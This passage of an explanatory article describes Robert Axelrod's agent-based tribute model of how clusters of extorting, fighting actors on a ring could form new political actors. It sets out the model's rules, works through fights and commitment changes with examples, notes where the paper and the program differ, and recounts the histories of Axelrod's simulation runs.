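# Axelrod's tribute model of how new political actors emerge

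## What question was the tribute model built to answer?

The tribute model is a computer simulation of how small political units combine into larger ones. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, built it to see whether groups of these units would come to behave like states. In the simulation, a few actors extort payments from each other, fight when a victim refuses to pay, and build up loyalties. Axelrod circulated the model in 1993, published it in 1995 and reprinted it in a book in 1997.

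In *A Model for the Emergence of New Political Actors*, Axelrod (1995) asked how new political actors can emerge from an aggregation of smaller ones. Political scientists had many concepts for describing this but no formal model that produced it. Their main formal tool was game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game theorist fixes the players at the start. If they are France and Germany, the theorist can work out whether they will trade, arm or fight, but not whether they will become one player. Axelrod saw the same gap in biology, where researchers had long taken many-celled organisms for granted and so had no rigorous account of how single cells came to form them.

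This complaint needs a qualification, because game theorists did study coalitions. A 1995 article by Axelrod and colleagues on alliances between computer companies, which he reprinted in the 1997 book, cites work by Sergiu Hart and Mordecai Kurz on how coalitions form. But the members of a coalition remain separate players, each with its own interests. A state is supposed to be more than a long-lasting alliance, and Axelrod devoted a good part of his work to defining the difference.

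In the model, a handful of actors, which can represent small states, are arranged in a ring. Each has some wealth, the model's only resource, which serves as both money and military strength. From time to time, a randomly chosen actor may demand tribute from another, which fights only if it would lose less wealth by fighting than by paying. Payments and fights change the actors' commitments, meaning how far each will back another in a later fight. Commitment grows between an actor that pays and the one that collects, and between actors that fight on the same side. It falls between actors that fight on opposite sides. In later fights, a neighbouring actor joins the side to which it is more committed, and the stronger the commitment, the more of its wealth it contributes. After many disputes, the ring contains clusters of actors that are all highly committed to each other, and these clusters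 are the candidates for new political actors.

### What a simulation can prove

Axelrod's method is called agent-based simulation. The modeller writes rules for individual agents, which may represent people, firms or nations, but does not program the group's behaviour directly. A computer applies the rules repeatedly, and the modeller observes what happens to the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) dates the method to the 1970s and 1980s and lists Axelrod's early work on cooperation among its first examples.

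The classic illustration is Thomas Schelling's model of housing, which Axelrod (2005) describes in *Advancing the Art of Simulation in the Social Sciences*. A family in the model moves only if more than a third of its immediate neighbours are of a different type, such as another ethnic group. Families start at random addresses and are fairly tolerant, yet very segregated neighbourhoods form. Segregation here is an emergent property, meaning a large-scale effect of agents interacting locally. Some complexity theorists also require the effect to be surprising, but Axelrod is sceptical because this raises the question of whom it must surprise.

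Axelrod claimed that the tribute model provides an "existence proof", the mathematical term for a proof that at least one object of a certain kind exists. The most direct way to give such a proof is to produce the object. Axelrod's example from simulation is the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. Anyone who runs it can see that very simple rules can produce extremely complex behaviour. In the same way, a single run of the tribute model in which separate actors turn into one larger actor would show that simple local rules are enough to make this happen. The program contains no founder, treaty or central authority, so the run would also count against the view that political units can only merge by design.

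What such a run says about real history is a separate matter. Joshua Epstein, a modeller then at the Brookings Institution, gave the approach its motto: "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." In logical notation, as Epstein (1999) wrote in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*, this is a claim about every large-scale pattern *x*:

∀*x* (¬G*x* ⊃ ¬E*x*)

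Explaining how a pattern emerged requires generating it from the interactions of individual agents. But rules that generate the pattern are only a candidate explanation, and possibly a weak one.

Epstein's example is a short set of formulas, found by the mathematician Michael Barnsley, that draws something very like a black spleenwort fern when applied repeatedly. But the formulas draw the fern in an order no plant could grow in, starting with the tip, then a few outer branches, eventually a chunk of root, then the tip again. A simulated empire could likewise reach a realistic final form through an unrealistic process. Two quite different sets of rules might also produce equally convincing empires. Epstein says researchers would then have to find out which rules are more plausible for the individual agents, perhaps in a psychology laboratory. When the agents are states, which can't readily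 be studied in a laboratory, most of that evidence would have to come from history.

Epstein points out that each run of a program is a strict deduction from its rules and starting values, so it proves that those rules lead from that start to that outcome. But it shows nothing about other starts. Axelrod and Tesfatsion write in *On-Line Guide for Newcomers to ABM* that simulation does not prove general theorems, and Axelrod advises modellers to do several dozen runs before they call a result typical. One run is enough to show that an outcome is possible, but a claim about what usually happens needs the extra runs.

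Philosophers of science call this kind of account a "how-possibly" explanation because it describes how something could have come about and leaves open whether it happened that way. Seselja applies the term to highly idealised agent-based models and recommends examining the results of whole classes of models, because it can be unclear what exactly a single model explains.

In the introduction to the model that he added in *The Complexity of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1997) made "no claim that this model is either realistic or very general". He also admitted that it was the most complicated model in the book and that, despite his wish for simplicity, it took a number of specific assumptions before new actors appeared. A modeller may search for rules that work when the aim is an existence proof, but the search weakens any inference to real states. Someone who keeps adjusting a model until it produces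 states will probably succeed, whether or not real ones formed that way.

### How to recognise a new actor

An existence proof also needs a definition of what it proves to exist. Without one, a modeller could call any group of friendly actors a new state. Axelrod therefore needed a test before running the model. He drew it largely from international law and practice on recognizing new states, and illustrated it with the thirteen American colonies that became the United States.

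| Criterion | What it involves | The thirteen colonies |
|---|---|---|
| Effective control over subordinates | Little rebellion | Low levels of rebellion, at least until the Civil War |
| | No independent "foreign policy" | A ban on treaties between individual states and other nations |
| Collective action ("all for one and one for all") | Paternalism: the strong protect the weak | Federal interests prevail over state interests in certain important domains |
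| | Joint foreign policy | A common policy in matters of war and peace |
| Recognition by others as an actor | No sub-points | Recognition of independence by nations such as France and Britain |

The test includes protection of the weak by the strong, but the American example instead has central control over some important resources, which lets the federal government override the states. A cluster could easily have a strong member that defends its neighbours without having a government that can overrule them. The model itself contains only actors and no government.

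Axelrod thought that trying to formulate the test might be as valuable as any model that passed it. The test gives critics something definite to dispute, and it separates the question of whether clusters form from the harder question of whether a cluster is an actor.

Axelrod used the United States to explain the test, but he called the American case "hardly typical" because the colonies had been independent only briefly and precariously before they united. He modelled what he saw as the more usual new actor, an empire in which a core unit dominates its neighbours. Russia grew this way from a small area around Moscow, and Rome and China grew by absorbing neighbouring lands. Axelrod built the model around a threat because coercion was central to such growth, as the historical sociologist Charles Tilly had argued.

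Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll had already built a simulation in which states take each other's territory. In Axelrod's tribute model, both sides lose wealth in a war, but borders don't move. Axelrod left out conquest partly because it would not create a new kind of actor. If the winner absorbed the loser, there would be fewer actors, but the survivor would only be an old actor with more land. He wanted the original actors to stay in place so that a new actor could be made up of them.

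### The break with the Prisoner's Dilemma

Axelrod was already famous for his work on cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version Douglas Hofstadter describes in the foreword to Axelrod's autobiography, *A Passion for Cooperation* (2023), each player gets three points if both cooperate and one point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets five and the other gets nothing. A player therefore scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but two defectors each score lower than two cooperators.

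In the early 1980s Axelrod held a tournament in which more than sixty computer programs played the prisoner's dilemma against each other over many rounds. The winner was tit for tat, a simple program that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod concluded that even egoists can sustain cooperation if they expect to keep meeting. He wanted to find ways for two self-interested powers, such as the United States and the Soviet Union, to avoid conflict.

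However well the two players get on, there are still two of them at the end. To study mergers Axelrod had to change most of the set-up:

- Extortion takes the place of cooperation. An actor in the tribute model cannot offer its neighbour a good deal. It can only threaten.
- Power is unequal. The Prisoner's Dilemma treats its two players alike, whereas tribute and war make some actors rich and others poor, and the rich can then extort more.
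- More than two parties can take part in the same quarrel, because third parties join in on the side to which they are more committed.

The two projects are closer on rationality than this list suggests. Standard game theorists assume that players calculate their best choice, but Axelrod assumed this in neither project. The tribute model's actors follow rules of thumb, since a full calculation would be practically impossible with so many parties over so long a time. Even commitment is more a habit than a strategy. Axelrod suggests reading it either as psychology, such as standing by those who have helped you, or as a political maxim, such as supporting those who may help you later. He did consider it new that the actors' behaviour changes as they apply the same rules to a growing record of past payments and fights.

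In the summer of 1995, at the height of the fighting in Bosnia, the United Nations invited Axelrod to speak about cooperation to non-governmental representatives of the warring factions in the former Yugoslavia. He recalls in the preface to the 1997 book that they wanted to know what the Prisoner's Dilemma had to do with a conflict among fifteen sides with very unequal power. The tribute model, by then two years old, allows for both unequal power and many sides.

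### A question of the early 1990s

The collapse of Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union helped make the question urgent, because political scientists could no longer treat the list of countries as fixed. In 1989 Axelrod visited Estonia, then a Soviet republic, and met Estonian nationalists and their ethnic Russian opponents separately because the hosts said a joint meeting was impossible. At the time he accepted the quip that in a conflict between Estonia and Moscow the winner would be the Red Army. Within two years the Soviet Union was gone and Estonia was independent. In western Europe, by contrast, countries were building larger common institutions.

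Axelrod also had an environmental reason for asking how new political actors emerge. The biologist Garrett Hardin had described the "tragedy of the commons", in which many independent users ruin a shared resource because nothing enforces their common interest over their private ones. One solution is for the users to form a single actor that can regulate them all. Nations can do this within their borders, but Axelrod saw no very effective actor that could do it for the planet. He added that an actor with the power to regulate may not use it well. The Soviet Union, for example, could have controlled pollution from its factories but chose higher production instead.

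This motive doesn't fit the model well. A body that protects the world's fisheries or forests would presumably need the consent of the countries that join it, which is closer to the American colonies than to Moscow's expansion. In 1997 Axelrod still described his interest as the positive process by which independent actors cooperate so well that they give up some of their independence, but he had simulated actors who extort tribute by threatening war. The model may show that larger units can form, but they form through coercion, so it offers limited support for hopes of global cooperation.

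*A Model of the Emergence of New Political Actors* (Axelrod, 1993) first appeared in November 1993 as a working paper of the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico for the study of complex systems. In it, Axelrod placed the work in the institute's tradition of explaining organisation from the bottom up. The standard reference is the 1995 version, a chapter in *Artificial Societies*, edited by Nigel Gilbert and Rosaria Conte. Axelrod's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) also lists a reprint in a 1994 volume from IOS Press, dated a year before the chapter it reprints, presumably because *Artificial Societies* came out late. In 1997 the chapter became the sixth of seven in *The Complexity of Cooperation*, under the heading "Building New Political Actors". A companion web page, the University of Michigan Center for the Study of Complex Systems' *Building New Political Actors* (1996), directed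 readers to the program's source code and documentation so that others could run the model.

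## How does one year of the model work?

A year in the tribute model consists of three chances to demand tribute, followed by a harvest. The computer picks an actor at random and calculates whether that actor has a worthwhile target. If so, the actor makes its demand, and the target pays or fights. The computer repeats this process twice, then adds 20 units of wealth to every actor as the harvest.

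An actor can have more than one turn in a year. Axelrod's prose description leaves this and some other points open, but his Pascal program, *Tribute40.p* on the Complexity of Cooperation Web Site, settles them. The program chooses the actor for each turn from all ten actors, so at least one actor gets more than one turn in 28% of years.

These are the settings of the base case:

| Quantity | Value |
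|---|---|
| Actors | 10, in a ring |
| Starting wealth | Random between 300 and 500, every value equally likely |
| Starting commitments | 100% to oneself, 0 to everyone else |
| Chances to make a demand | 3 a year |
| Full tribute | 250 |
| Damage in a fight | 25% of the other side's strength |
| Change in commitment | 10 percentage points |
| Harvest | 20 per actor per year |
| Typical run | 1,000 years |

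Axelrod chose these numbers for convenience and called them "somewhat arbitrary", but their proportions matter. The full tribute is more than half of the average actor's starting wealth, and it takes twelve and a half harvests to replace. The same payment is a minor expense for an actor that has built up 10,000 in wealth.

The random draw reflects the idea that ambitious leaders and potential disputes arise by chance. An actor is therefore no more likely to get a turn if it is rich or has a weak neighbour, though its wealth affects what it does with the turn.

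### Choosing a target

At the start nobody has any commitments, so an active actor can demand tribute only from its two neighbours. It wants a target weak enough to give in, or at least to do little harm in a fight, but rich enough to be worth robbing. Axelrod combined these aims in two formulas:

vulnerability = (demander's wealth − target's wealth) / demander's wealth

value = vulnerability × possible payment

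The possible payment is 250, or all the target's wealth if the target has less than that. The actor picks the target with the highest value. If neither neighbour is poorer than the actor, no value is above zero and the actor makes no demand. At the start, this applies to one actor in three on average.

Suppose the active actor has a wealth of 480 and its neighbours have 320 and 420. The neighbours' vulnerabilities are 0.33 and 0.125, and both could pay the full tribute of 250. Multiplying vulnerability by payment gives values of about 83 and 31, so the actor threatens the poorer neighbour.

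The poorest target is not always the best one, though. For a demander with 2,000, a neighbour with 250 has a value of 219, one with 600 has a value of 175, and one with 100 has a value of only 95. For any lone demander with at least 500, the ideal target has exactly 250, because more wealth would make the target harder to beat without raising the payment. A demander with less than 500 does best with a target half as rich as itself.

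Axelrod fixed the full tribute so that actors would not have to calculate how much to demand. This rules out bargaining, so a target can't offer 100 to be left alone, and a demander can't ask for less to avoid a war.

### When does a target pay?

The target fights only if it would lose less by fighting than by paying. If it pays, it loses 250, or everything it has if that is less. If it fights, it loses an amount equal to a quarter of the strength of the demander's side, which for now is just the demander's wealth.

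If a target without allies has 250 or more, it therefore pays only when a quarter of the demander's strength is at least 250, which means a strength of at least 1,000. If it has less than 250, it would lose everything by paying, so it pays only when it would also lose everything by fighting. This happens when the demander's strength is at least four times the target's wealth.

| Target's wealth | Strength the demander's side needs |
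|---|---|
| 50 | 200 |
| 100 | 400 |
| 200 | 800 |
| 250 or more | 1,000 |

No actor starts with more than 500 or less than 300, so nobody pays at first. Every early demand ends in a fight.

Each side in a fight loses 25% of the other side's strength. Axelrod took this rule from the English engineer Frederick Lanchester, who described attrition in battle mathematically in 1916. In Axelrod's example, a demander with 400 fights a target with 300. The demander loses 75 and the target loses 100, leaving them with 325 and 200. Both are poorer, but the gap between them has grown from 100 to 125. When neither side has allies, every fight widens the gap by a quarter. The fight ends after one exchange of damage, and no actor takes anything from another.

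*Complex Behaviors in Artificial Societies* (Minta Gómez, 2024), a physics thesis from Ecuador, writes the model's rules as equations. The equations correctly give the weaker side the larger loss, although the accompanying text says the stronger side suffers more.

A fight therefore never makes the demander richer. What it can do is make the target poor enough to pay next time. Take a demander with 500 that threatens a neighbour with 300 three times before the next harvest:

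1. The neighbour fights, because fighting costs 125 and paying costs 250. The demander falls to 425 and the neighbour to 175.
2. The neighbour now has less than 250, but the demander would need 700 to make it pay. They fight again and end with about 381 and 69.
3. The demander now needs only 275, so the neighbour hands over its last 69.

The demander finishes with 450, less than it started with. The two fights have destroyed 350 units of wealth, and the demander has collected 69.

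The demander could have foreseen the first two refusals, because all wealths and commitments are common knowledge in the model. But the rule for choosing a target doesn't include calculating the target's reply. Axelrod described such demanders as overconfident, and he also tried a more careful rule that leaves out targets who would fight. In the base case, wars happen because actors apply a crude rule of thumb to perfect information, not because of secrets or bluffs.

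A demander also cannot back down after a refusal, even when it will lose more by fighting than by dropping its demand. Axelrod justified this rule by assuming that the demander needs to protect its reputation for carrying out threats. That is a strong assumption, since the model doesn't include reputations. Backing down would not hurt the demander later, because no other actor would take the dropped threat into account.

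### Who joins a fight?

Once actors have commitments, a dispute can involve more than two of them. An actor that joins the side to which it is more committed contributes a percentage of its wealth equal to that commitment. If it is equally committed to the demander and the target, it stays neutral.

An actor joins a side only if it is more committed to that side than to the other, so a very small difference can decide whether it joins. An actor with a 100% commitment to the demander and 90% to the target puts all its wealth behind the demander. If its commitment to the target also rises to 100%, it contributes nothing to either side. The size of the gap between the two commitments doesn't affect how much an actor contributes once it joins.

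Each side's strength is the total that its members contribute:

*D* = demander's wealth + the sum of (commitment to the demander × wealth) over the demander's allies

*T* = target's wealth + the sum of (commitment to the target × wealth) over the target's allies

Vulnerability then becomes (*D* − *T*) / *D*, and an actor can make a demand only if *D* is greater than *T*. The amount the target can pay still depends on its own wealth, because its allies help it fight but don't help it pay.

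Axelrod wanted disputes to resemble land warfare, so he required contiguity, meaning that each alliance must form an unbroken stretch of the ring. For example, actor 5 can demand tribute from actor 8 only if 6 and 7 are both more committed to 5 than to 8. Likewise, actor 10 can help defend 8 only if 9 does too.

A neutral actor can therefore protect a distant one without doing anything. If 6 were equally committed to 5 and 8, it would block the way, and 5 could reach 8 only by going round the ring in the other direction, with the support of every actor in between. Neutrality can also leave a target exposed. If 9 stays neutral, 10 can't help 8, even if 10 is fully committed to 8.

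Contiguity also explains how an actor's reach grows. Once a neighbour has some commitment to the actor, it may let the actor through to the next one along, and so on around the ring.

In all these calculations, every actor knows exactly who would join and how much they would bring. Axelrod acknowledged that this assumption is less realistic for commitments than for wealth, which outsiders can usually estimate roughly. Real governments, for example, have often gone to war after misjudging who would help their opponent.

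### How allies change the decision

The damage to the target's side is a quarter of *D*, however many allies the target has. Those allies absorb part of the damage, however, because each member's loss is in proportion to what it contributed. Minta Gómez gives these shares as equations, which come to the following:

loss of a member of the target's side = ¼ × *D* × (its contribution / *T*)

loss of a member of the demander's side = ¼ × *T* × (its contribution / *D*)

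The target contributes all its wealth, *w*, so it loses ¼ × *D* × *w* / *T* if it fights. A target with wealth of 250 or more pays only when *D* is at least 1,000 × *T* / *w*. For example, if it provides half of its side's strength, it fights any opposing side with a strength below 2,000. A target with less than 250 pays only when *D* is at least four times *T*.

These formulas imply that an actor with wealth of 1,000 or more never refuses a demand, whatever allies it has. The demander's side must be stronger, so *D* / *T* is greater than one, and fighting costs the target more than a quarter of its own wealth. For an actor with at least 1,000, that is more than the 250 it would pay in tribute. Every fight therefore begins when an actor with less than 1,000 refuses a demand. Richer actors fight only when they make the demand or join somebody else's dispute.

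This happens because the tribute is fixed while the damage from a fight grows with the actors' wealth, so paying becomes the better choice as actors get richer. A lone actor with 5,000 that faces a demander with 6,000 pays 250 rather than lose 1,500, even though the two are almost equal in strength. The rule does not account for pride or for the fear that paying will invite more demands.

### A worked fight

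Suppose actor 5 has a wealth of 1,200 and demands tribute from actor 7, which has 400. Actor 6 lies between them, with a wealth of 500 and a 20% commitment to 5. Actor 8 is on the far side of 7, with a wealth of 600 and a 50% commitment to 7.

Actor 5 would threaten 6 if 6 had no defenders, because 6 would then have a value of 146, higher than that of 7. So suppose that 6 also has weaker mutual commitments of 10% with 7 and 20% with 8. If 5 threatened 6, then 7 and 8 would defend it and lower its value to about 113. All other commitments are zero. Actor 4, the other neighbour of 5, is as rich as 5 and so a poor target.

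When actor 5 considers actor 7 as a target instead, actor 6 sides with 5, because its commitment to 5 is 20% and its commitment to 7 is only 10%. It therefore contributes 20% of its wealth, which is 100. Actor 8 sides with 7 and contributes 300.

*D* = 1,200 + 100 = 1,300

*T* = 400 + 300 = 700

Actor 7's vulnerability is 600 / 1,300, or about 0.46. Multiplying this by a payment of 250 gives about 115, slightly more than the value for actor 6, so actor 5 demands payment from actor 7.

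Actor 7 now decides whether to fight or pay. Its side would suffer damage of 325, a quarter of 1,300. Because 7 provides four-sevenths of that side's strength, it would lose about 186 itself. That is less than the 250 demanded, so it fights. Without 8 as an ally, it would bear the whole 325 and would pay instead.

The demander's side suffers damage of 175, a quarter of 700, and the four losses are as follows:

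| Actor | Role | Wealth before | Contribution | Loss | Wealth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Demander | 1,200 | 1,200 | 161.5 | 1,038.5 |
| 6 | Ally of 5 | 500 | 100 | 13.5 | 486.5 |
| 7 | Target | 400 | 400 | 185.7 | 214.3 |
| 8 | Ally of 7 | 600 | 300 | 139.3 | 460.7 |

Actor 7 saves about 64 by fighting instead of paying, but 8 loses about 139, so together they lose 75 more than if 7 had paid the tribute. Actor 7 ignores 8's loss when deciding whether to fight. According to a comment in the code on the Complexity of Cooperation Web Site, the decision "considers only damage to j, not helpers", where j is the target. Actor 8's commitment brings it into the fight automatically. Actors in the model can't refuse to help, even if the cause is bad or they would lose too much.

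The war takes place only because the tribute is fixed at 250. Actor 7 would have paid any amount up to about 186. If actor 5 had been able to demand 180, it would have gained 180 instead of losing 162, and the other three would also have been better off.

### How commitments change

After each payment or fight, the program updates the commitments in steps of 10 percentage points, keeping them between 0 and 100%. Axelrod justified the direction of each change, mostly with examples from history. He argued that tribute strengthens the payer's commitment because a dominated state often has to support the state that dominates it, as many Latin American states supported the United States in the Second World War after Pearl Harbor. Tribute also strengthens the collector's commitment because the collector wants to protect a source of future income. Fighting on the same side strengthens commitment,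 as it did between the United States and South Korea after the Korean War, and fighting on opposite sides weakens it, as it did between France and Germany after the First World War.

In the example fight, the commitment between 5 and 6 rises from 20% to 30%, and the one between 7 and 8 rises from 50% to 60%. Actor 6 fought against 7 and 8, so its commitment with 7 falls from 10% to 0, and its commitment with 8 falls from 20% to 10%. Actor 5 had no commitment to 7 or 8, so those commitments stay at 0.

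These small changes can affect who is threatened next. Suppose the computer draws 5 again before the harvest. Actor 7 no longer has any commitment to 6, so it would stay neutral if 5 threatened 6. Actor 8 still has a 10% commitment to 6, but the contiguity rule prevents it from joining without 7. With no defenders, 6 has a value of about 133, compared with about 126 for 7, so 5 threatens 6, the ally that has just fought beside it. Actor 6 would lose about 260 by fighting alone, so it pays 250, and its commitment to 5 rises to 40%.

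The model treats this as another reason for 6 to support 5, though in most accounts of politics it would be a betrayal. Axelrod's argument about domination partly explains this, because a client state may have little choice. But the program uses a single number for loyalty, fear and financial interest, so it can't distinguish a willing ally from a frightened one.

The model also simplifies how commitment changes. Each change is a fixed step, so a poor actor's payment of its last 20 units raises commitment by as much as a payment of 250. Commitment doesn't fade with time, so an alliance can go unused for centuries without weakening. It also can't fall below zero, so there is no lasting hatred. Two actors that have fought ten wars against each other may have zero commitment, the same as two that have never met, and one payment raises it to 10% in either case.

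In the base case, two actors are always equally committed to each other, because both commitments start at zero and every event changes them by the same amount. The help they give each other can still be very unequal. If two actors have a 10% commitment to each other, and one has a wealth of 5,000 and the other 100, the richer one contributes 500 to the poorer one's fights and receives 10 in its own.

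A payment affects commitment between only one pair of actors, whereas a fight that draws in all ten affects it in all 45 pairs. If each side has five members, commitment rises in the 20 pairs on the same side and falls in the 25 pairs on opposite sides, except where it is already at a limit. Repeated fights of this kind can quickly divide the ring into clusters.

According to the log at the top of the code, Axelrod began the program in October 1992 and added commitments, which he called loyalty, in version 3.0, begun in January 1993. He added the requirement that alliances be contiguous in version 3.1. Both rules are among the specific assumptions he later said he needed to produce new actors.

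### The harvest

After the third turn, each actor receives a harvest of 20 units, regardless of its wealth. Wealth earns no interest and cannot be invested, so an actor can gain more than 20 units a year only by collecting tribute. The harvest is the only source of new wealth, because payments transfer wealth between actors and fights destroy it.

The ten actors in the ring together receive 200 a year. The fight in the worked example destroyed 500, which is a quarter of the two sides' combined wealth and two and a half years of income for all ten actors. Fights between larger alliances destroy more because more wealth is at stake. If all ten actors took part with full commitment, one fight would destroy a quarter of all the wealth in the model.

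For comparison, the program also records how much each actor would have had if left alone. An actor that starts with 400 and receives only its harvest has 20,400 after 1,000 years.

### Where the paper and the program differ

In the text he posted online, Axelrod misstated the rule for choosing a target. He gave the possible payment as "the maximum" of the target's wealth and 250, but the program uses the smaller of the two. In the version printed in the 1997 book, he wrote "the lesser", and Minta Gómez also uses the minimum.

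The model counts a target as able to pay the smaller of 250 and its wealth, because using the larger would produce absurd choices. An actor with no wealth would count as able to pay 250 and would be as vulnerable as possible, so a lone demander with 900 would prefer it to any other neighbour. Rich targets would also look too attractive, since one with 800 would count as able to pay 800 even though it can never owe more than 250.

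There is also a harmless discrepancy about very weak targets. Axelrod wrote that if one side has too little wealth to suffer the full damage, both sides lose proportionally less. In his example, the demander has 400 and the target has 50. The demander could do 100 in damage, but the target has only half of that to lose, so the demander should lose half of its normal 12.5, or 6.25. Axelrod gives 12.5 in both the posted text and the book. The program also gives 12.5, because it limits the target's loss to what it has and leaves the demander's loss unchanged.

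Neither version of the rule affects the base case, because the rule would matter only if the demander's side were more than four times as strong as the target's. A target in that position would lose everything by fighting, so it pays instead.

The constants in Axelrod's posted program differ from the base case in two ways. The run lasts 100 years instead of 1,000, and actors 3 and 5 start with a 10% commitment to each other instead of none. Axelrod (1996), in *Tribute README*, told users to set up a run by changing the constants at the top of the code.

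This early tie has no effect at first. Actor 4 lies between actors 3 and 5 and has no commitment to either, so contiguity prevents 3 and 5 from helping each other. The tie can begin to matter once 4 becomes committed to one of them. A user can run the base case by setting the number of years to 1,000 and the initial loyalty option to 0. The other settings that affect it, including the full tribute, the damage rate and the harvest, already match Axelrod's description.

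## What happened in Axelrod's five runs?

Axelrod described five runs of the base case and called each run a population. The runs differed only in the actors' starting wealths and the order in which actors got their turns, but these differences produced a ruinous series of wars in one population and eight centuries of peace in another.

Much of the story concerns actor 5 because the program on the Complexity of Cooperation Web Site logs individual payments and fights only if they involve one actor that the user picks in advance. A comment in the code says this is usually actor 5. For the other actors, the program prints only summaries, every 25 years in the posted version. The number 5 is a position on the ring, so actor 5 in one population is unrelated to actor 5 in another.

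### How actor 5 got started

In population 1, actor 5 made its first demand in year 9. Its neighbour, actor 4, refused, and both lost wealth in the fight. Actor 5 tried again in year 10, and this time actor 4 paid.

Actor 5 started with 500 at most, and nine harvests would have brought it to 680, less whatever it lost in the first fight. A target with less than 250 pays only if the demander's side is at least four times as strong as its own, so actor 4 can't have had more than about 150 by then.

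Axelrod attributes this weakness to the fight in year 9, but the fight can't fully explain it. Actor 4 lost at most 165 in that fight, and an actor that had lived in peace until then would have had at least 460. Actor 4 must have lost a lot of wealth earlier, most likely in fights with actor 3, its neighbour on the other side.

In year 11, actor 5 threatened actor 3, which also paid. Actor 4 lies between them, and its new 10% commitment to actor 5 made it join actor 5's side, which allowed actor 5 to reach actor 3. By the same arithmetic, actor 3 had less than 200 when it paid. Actor 5 seems to have profited because two neighbours had weakened each other by fighting.

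In year 14, actor 5 demanded tribute from actor 2, which refused. Actors 3 and 4, which had just paid actor 5, fought on its side. They can't have helped much in the fighting. Both had handed over everything they owned, so unless they had collected tribute themselves, they had at most 60 and 80 units by then, and their 10% commitments meant contributing at most 6 and 8. They helped mainly by letting actor 5 reach actor 2. The fight then raised all three commitments among the allies by 10 percentage points, so within five years of first receiving tribute, actor 5 had the beginnings of a cluster.

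### Three different histories

These are the three populations that Axelrod described in some detail:

| | Population 1 | Population 2 | Population 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy actors | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Fights | Many at first, then fewer, then many again in the last century | None after year 200 | Uneven |
| Total wealth | Collapses around year 900 | Grows steadily | Several moderate declines |

About populations 4 and 5 he wrote only that they showed still other combinations.

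The three wealthy actors in population 1 were 5, 2 and 4. Actor 4 had lost everything in year 10 but became one of the richest actors, and it ended up on the opposite side from actor 5.

Population 2 split into two clusters by year 50, kept fighting for a while, and had stopped by year 200. With no fights to destroy wealth, the ring kept its full harvest from then on, a total of 160,000 by the end of the run. Some actors may still have paid tribute during this time. The peace also preserved the clusters, because commitments don't fade over time.

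### The fall of the richest actor

For about 900 years, actor 5 was usually the richest actor in population 1. Then in year 911, actor 10 demanded tribute from actor 9, which refused. The fight drew in all ten actors in the ring, with actors 5 to 9 on one side and the remaining five on the other. Axelrod called it a "world war".

Actor 5 joined this dispute only because it had a 10% commitment to actor 9 and none to actor 10. It contributed 10% of its wealth and lost little.

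Later that year, actor 9 demanded tribute from actor 10, and the same two alliances fought again. The first fight had raised actor 5's commitment to actor 9, so actor 5 now contributed 20%.

The two actors who started these events were poor. An actor with 1,000 or more never refuses a demand, so actor 9 in the first fight and actor 10 in the second each had less than 1,000.

Actor 10 was the attacker in the first fight, and actor 9 was the attacker in the second. An actor makes a demand only if its side is stronger, so the advantage had shifted from actor 10's side to actor 9's. The first fight's damage can't explain this shift, because fighting hurts the weaker side more. The most likely cause is the rise in commitments, which doubled the contribution of actor 5, the richest actor on the ring. Actor 5's support protected actor 9 and probably also made it strong enough to attack.

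Five more world wars followed between 915 and 918, with the same alliances but different demanders and targets. Each one raised the commitments within both alliances, so each side brought more wealth to the next. A simplified calculation shows how fast the costs grow. Suppose that the two sides are always equally strong, that actor 9 is always the one actor 5 is helping, and that there are no harvests or payments in between. An ally then loses a quarter of what it contributes:

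| World war | Share of its wealth that actor 5 contributes | Share of its wealth that it loses | Wealth left, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| 2 | 20% | 5% | 92.6% |
| 3 | 30% | 7.5% | 85.7% |
| 4 | 40% | 10% | 77.1% |
| 5 | 50% | 12.5% | 67.5% |
| 6 | 60% | 15% | 57.4% |
| 7 | 70% | 17.5% | 47.3% |

In this calculation, actor 5 loses about 7% of its wealth in the first two wars together and 30% of what it has left in the last two. The losses in the actual run were worse. According to Axelrod, the fights of this period destroyed more than three-quarters of the ring's wealth, and the richest actors on both sides declined sharply. The calculation may understate the losses partly because an actor contributes everything it has when it is the demander or the target.

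Axelrod called this "imperial overstretch", a term the historian Paul Kennedy used for the danger that strong powers take on too many commitments. He compared actor 5 to the Habsburgs and Britain, and found it striking that a model he had built for another purpose produced such a decline.

Much of this follows from the rules, though. Actor 5 couldn't refuse to help, couldn't drop an ally, and became more committed to an ally every time they fought together. Once two alliances that cover the whole ring start fighting, each war makes the next one bigger unless an actor changes sides. Axelrod didn't program the timing, or that two poor actors could set off the fighting after nine centuries.

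### Tribute inside a cluster

In quieter times, the strongest member of a cluster demands tribute from the weaker ones, whose harvests slowly replace what they have paid. It spreads the burden without needing a plan, because a member that has just handed over its last 250 is not worth targeting at first, so the next demand usually falls on another. Axelrod pointed out that this rotation has the unintended effect of keeping all the weak members weak.

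An actor gets 0.3 turns a year on average, so even if every turn brought in the full tribute of 250, it would collect only 75 a year. Its own harvest raises that to 95, but the harvests of the whole ring total 200. A single actor therefore can't normally absorb all the growth, which helps explain why none of the three populations in the table ended with only one rich actor.

Sometimes a weak member of a cluster avoids demands for long enough that it can grow and take tribute from even weaker members. With a few lucky turns at that stage, it becomes too rich to be worth threatening. This happened in population 3 after year 100, when actor 5 grew rich in a cluster of actors 4 to 8, whose strongest member was actor 7.

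The formula for choosing targets shows why wealth protects an actor in this position. Suppose the strongest member has 10,000 and no allies join in. A second actor with 5,000 has a target value of 125, because it can pay the full 250 but is only half as vulnerable as an actor with nothing. A poor member with 130 has a target value of about 128, so it is the better target.

Contiguity may also have protected actor 5, although Axelrod doesn't mention it. Actor 6 lies between actors 5 and 7. If actor 6 was equally committed to both, it would have stayed neutral and blocked the direct route from 7 to 5. Neutral actors also limit the rotation of tribute. In a cluster whose members are all 100% committed to each other, the strongest actor can demand tribute only from its two immediate neighbours, because neutral actors block its way to everyone else.

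### When clusters fight among themselves

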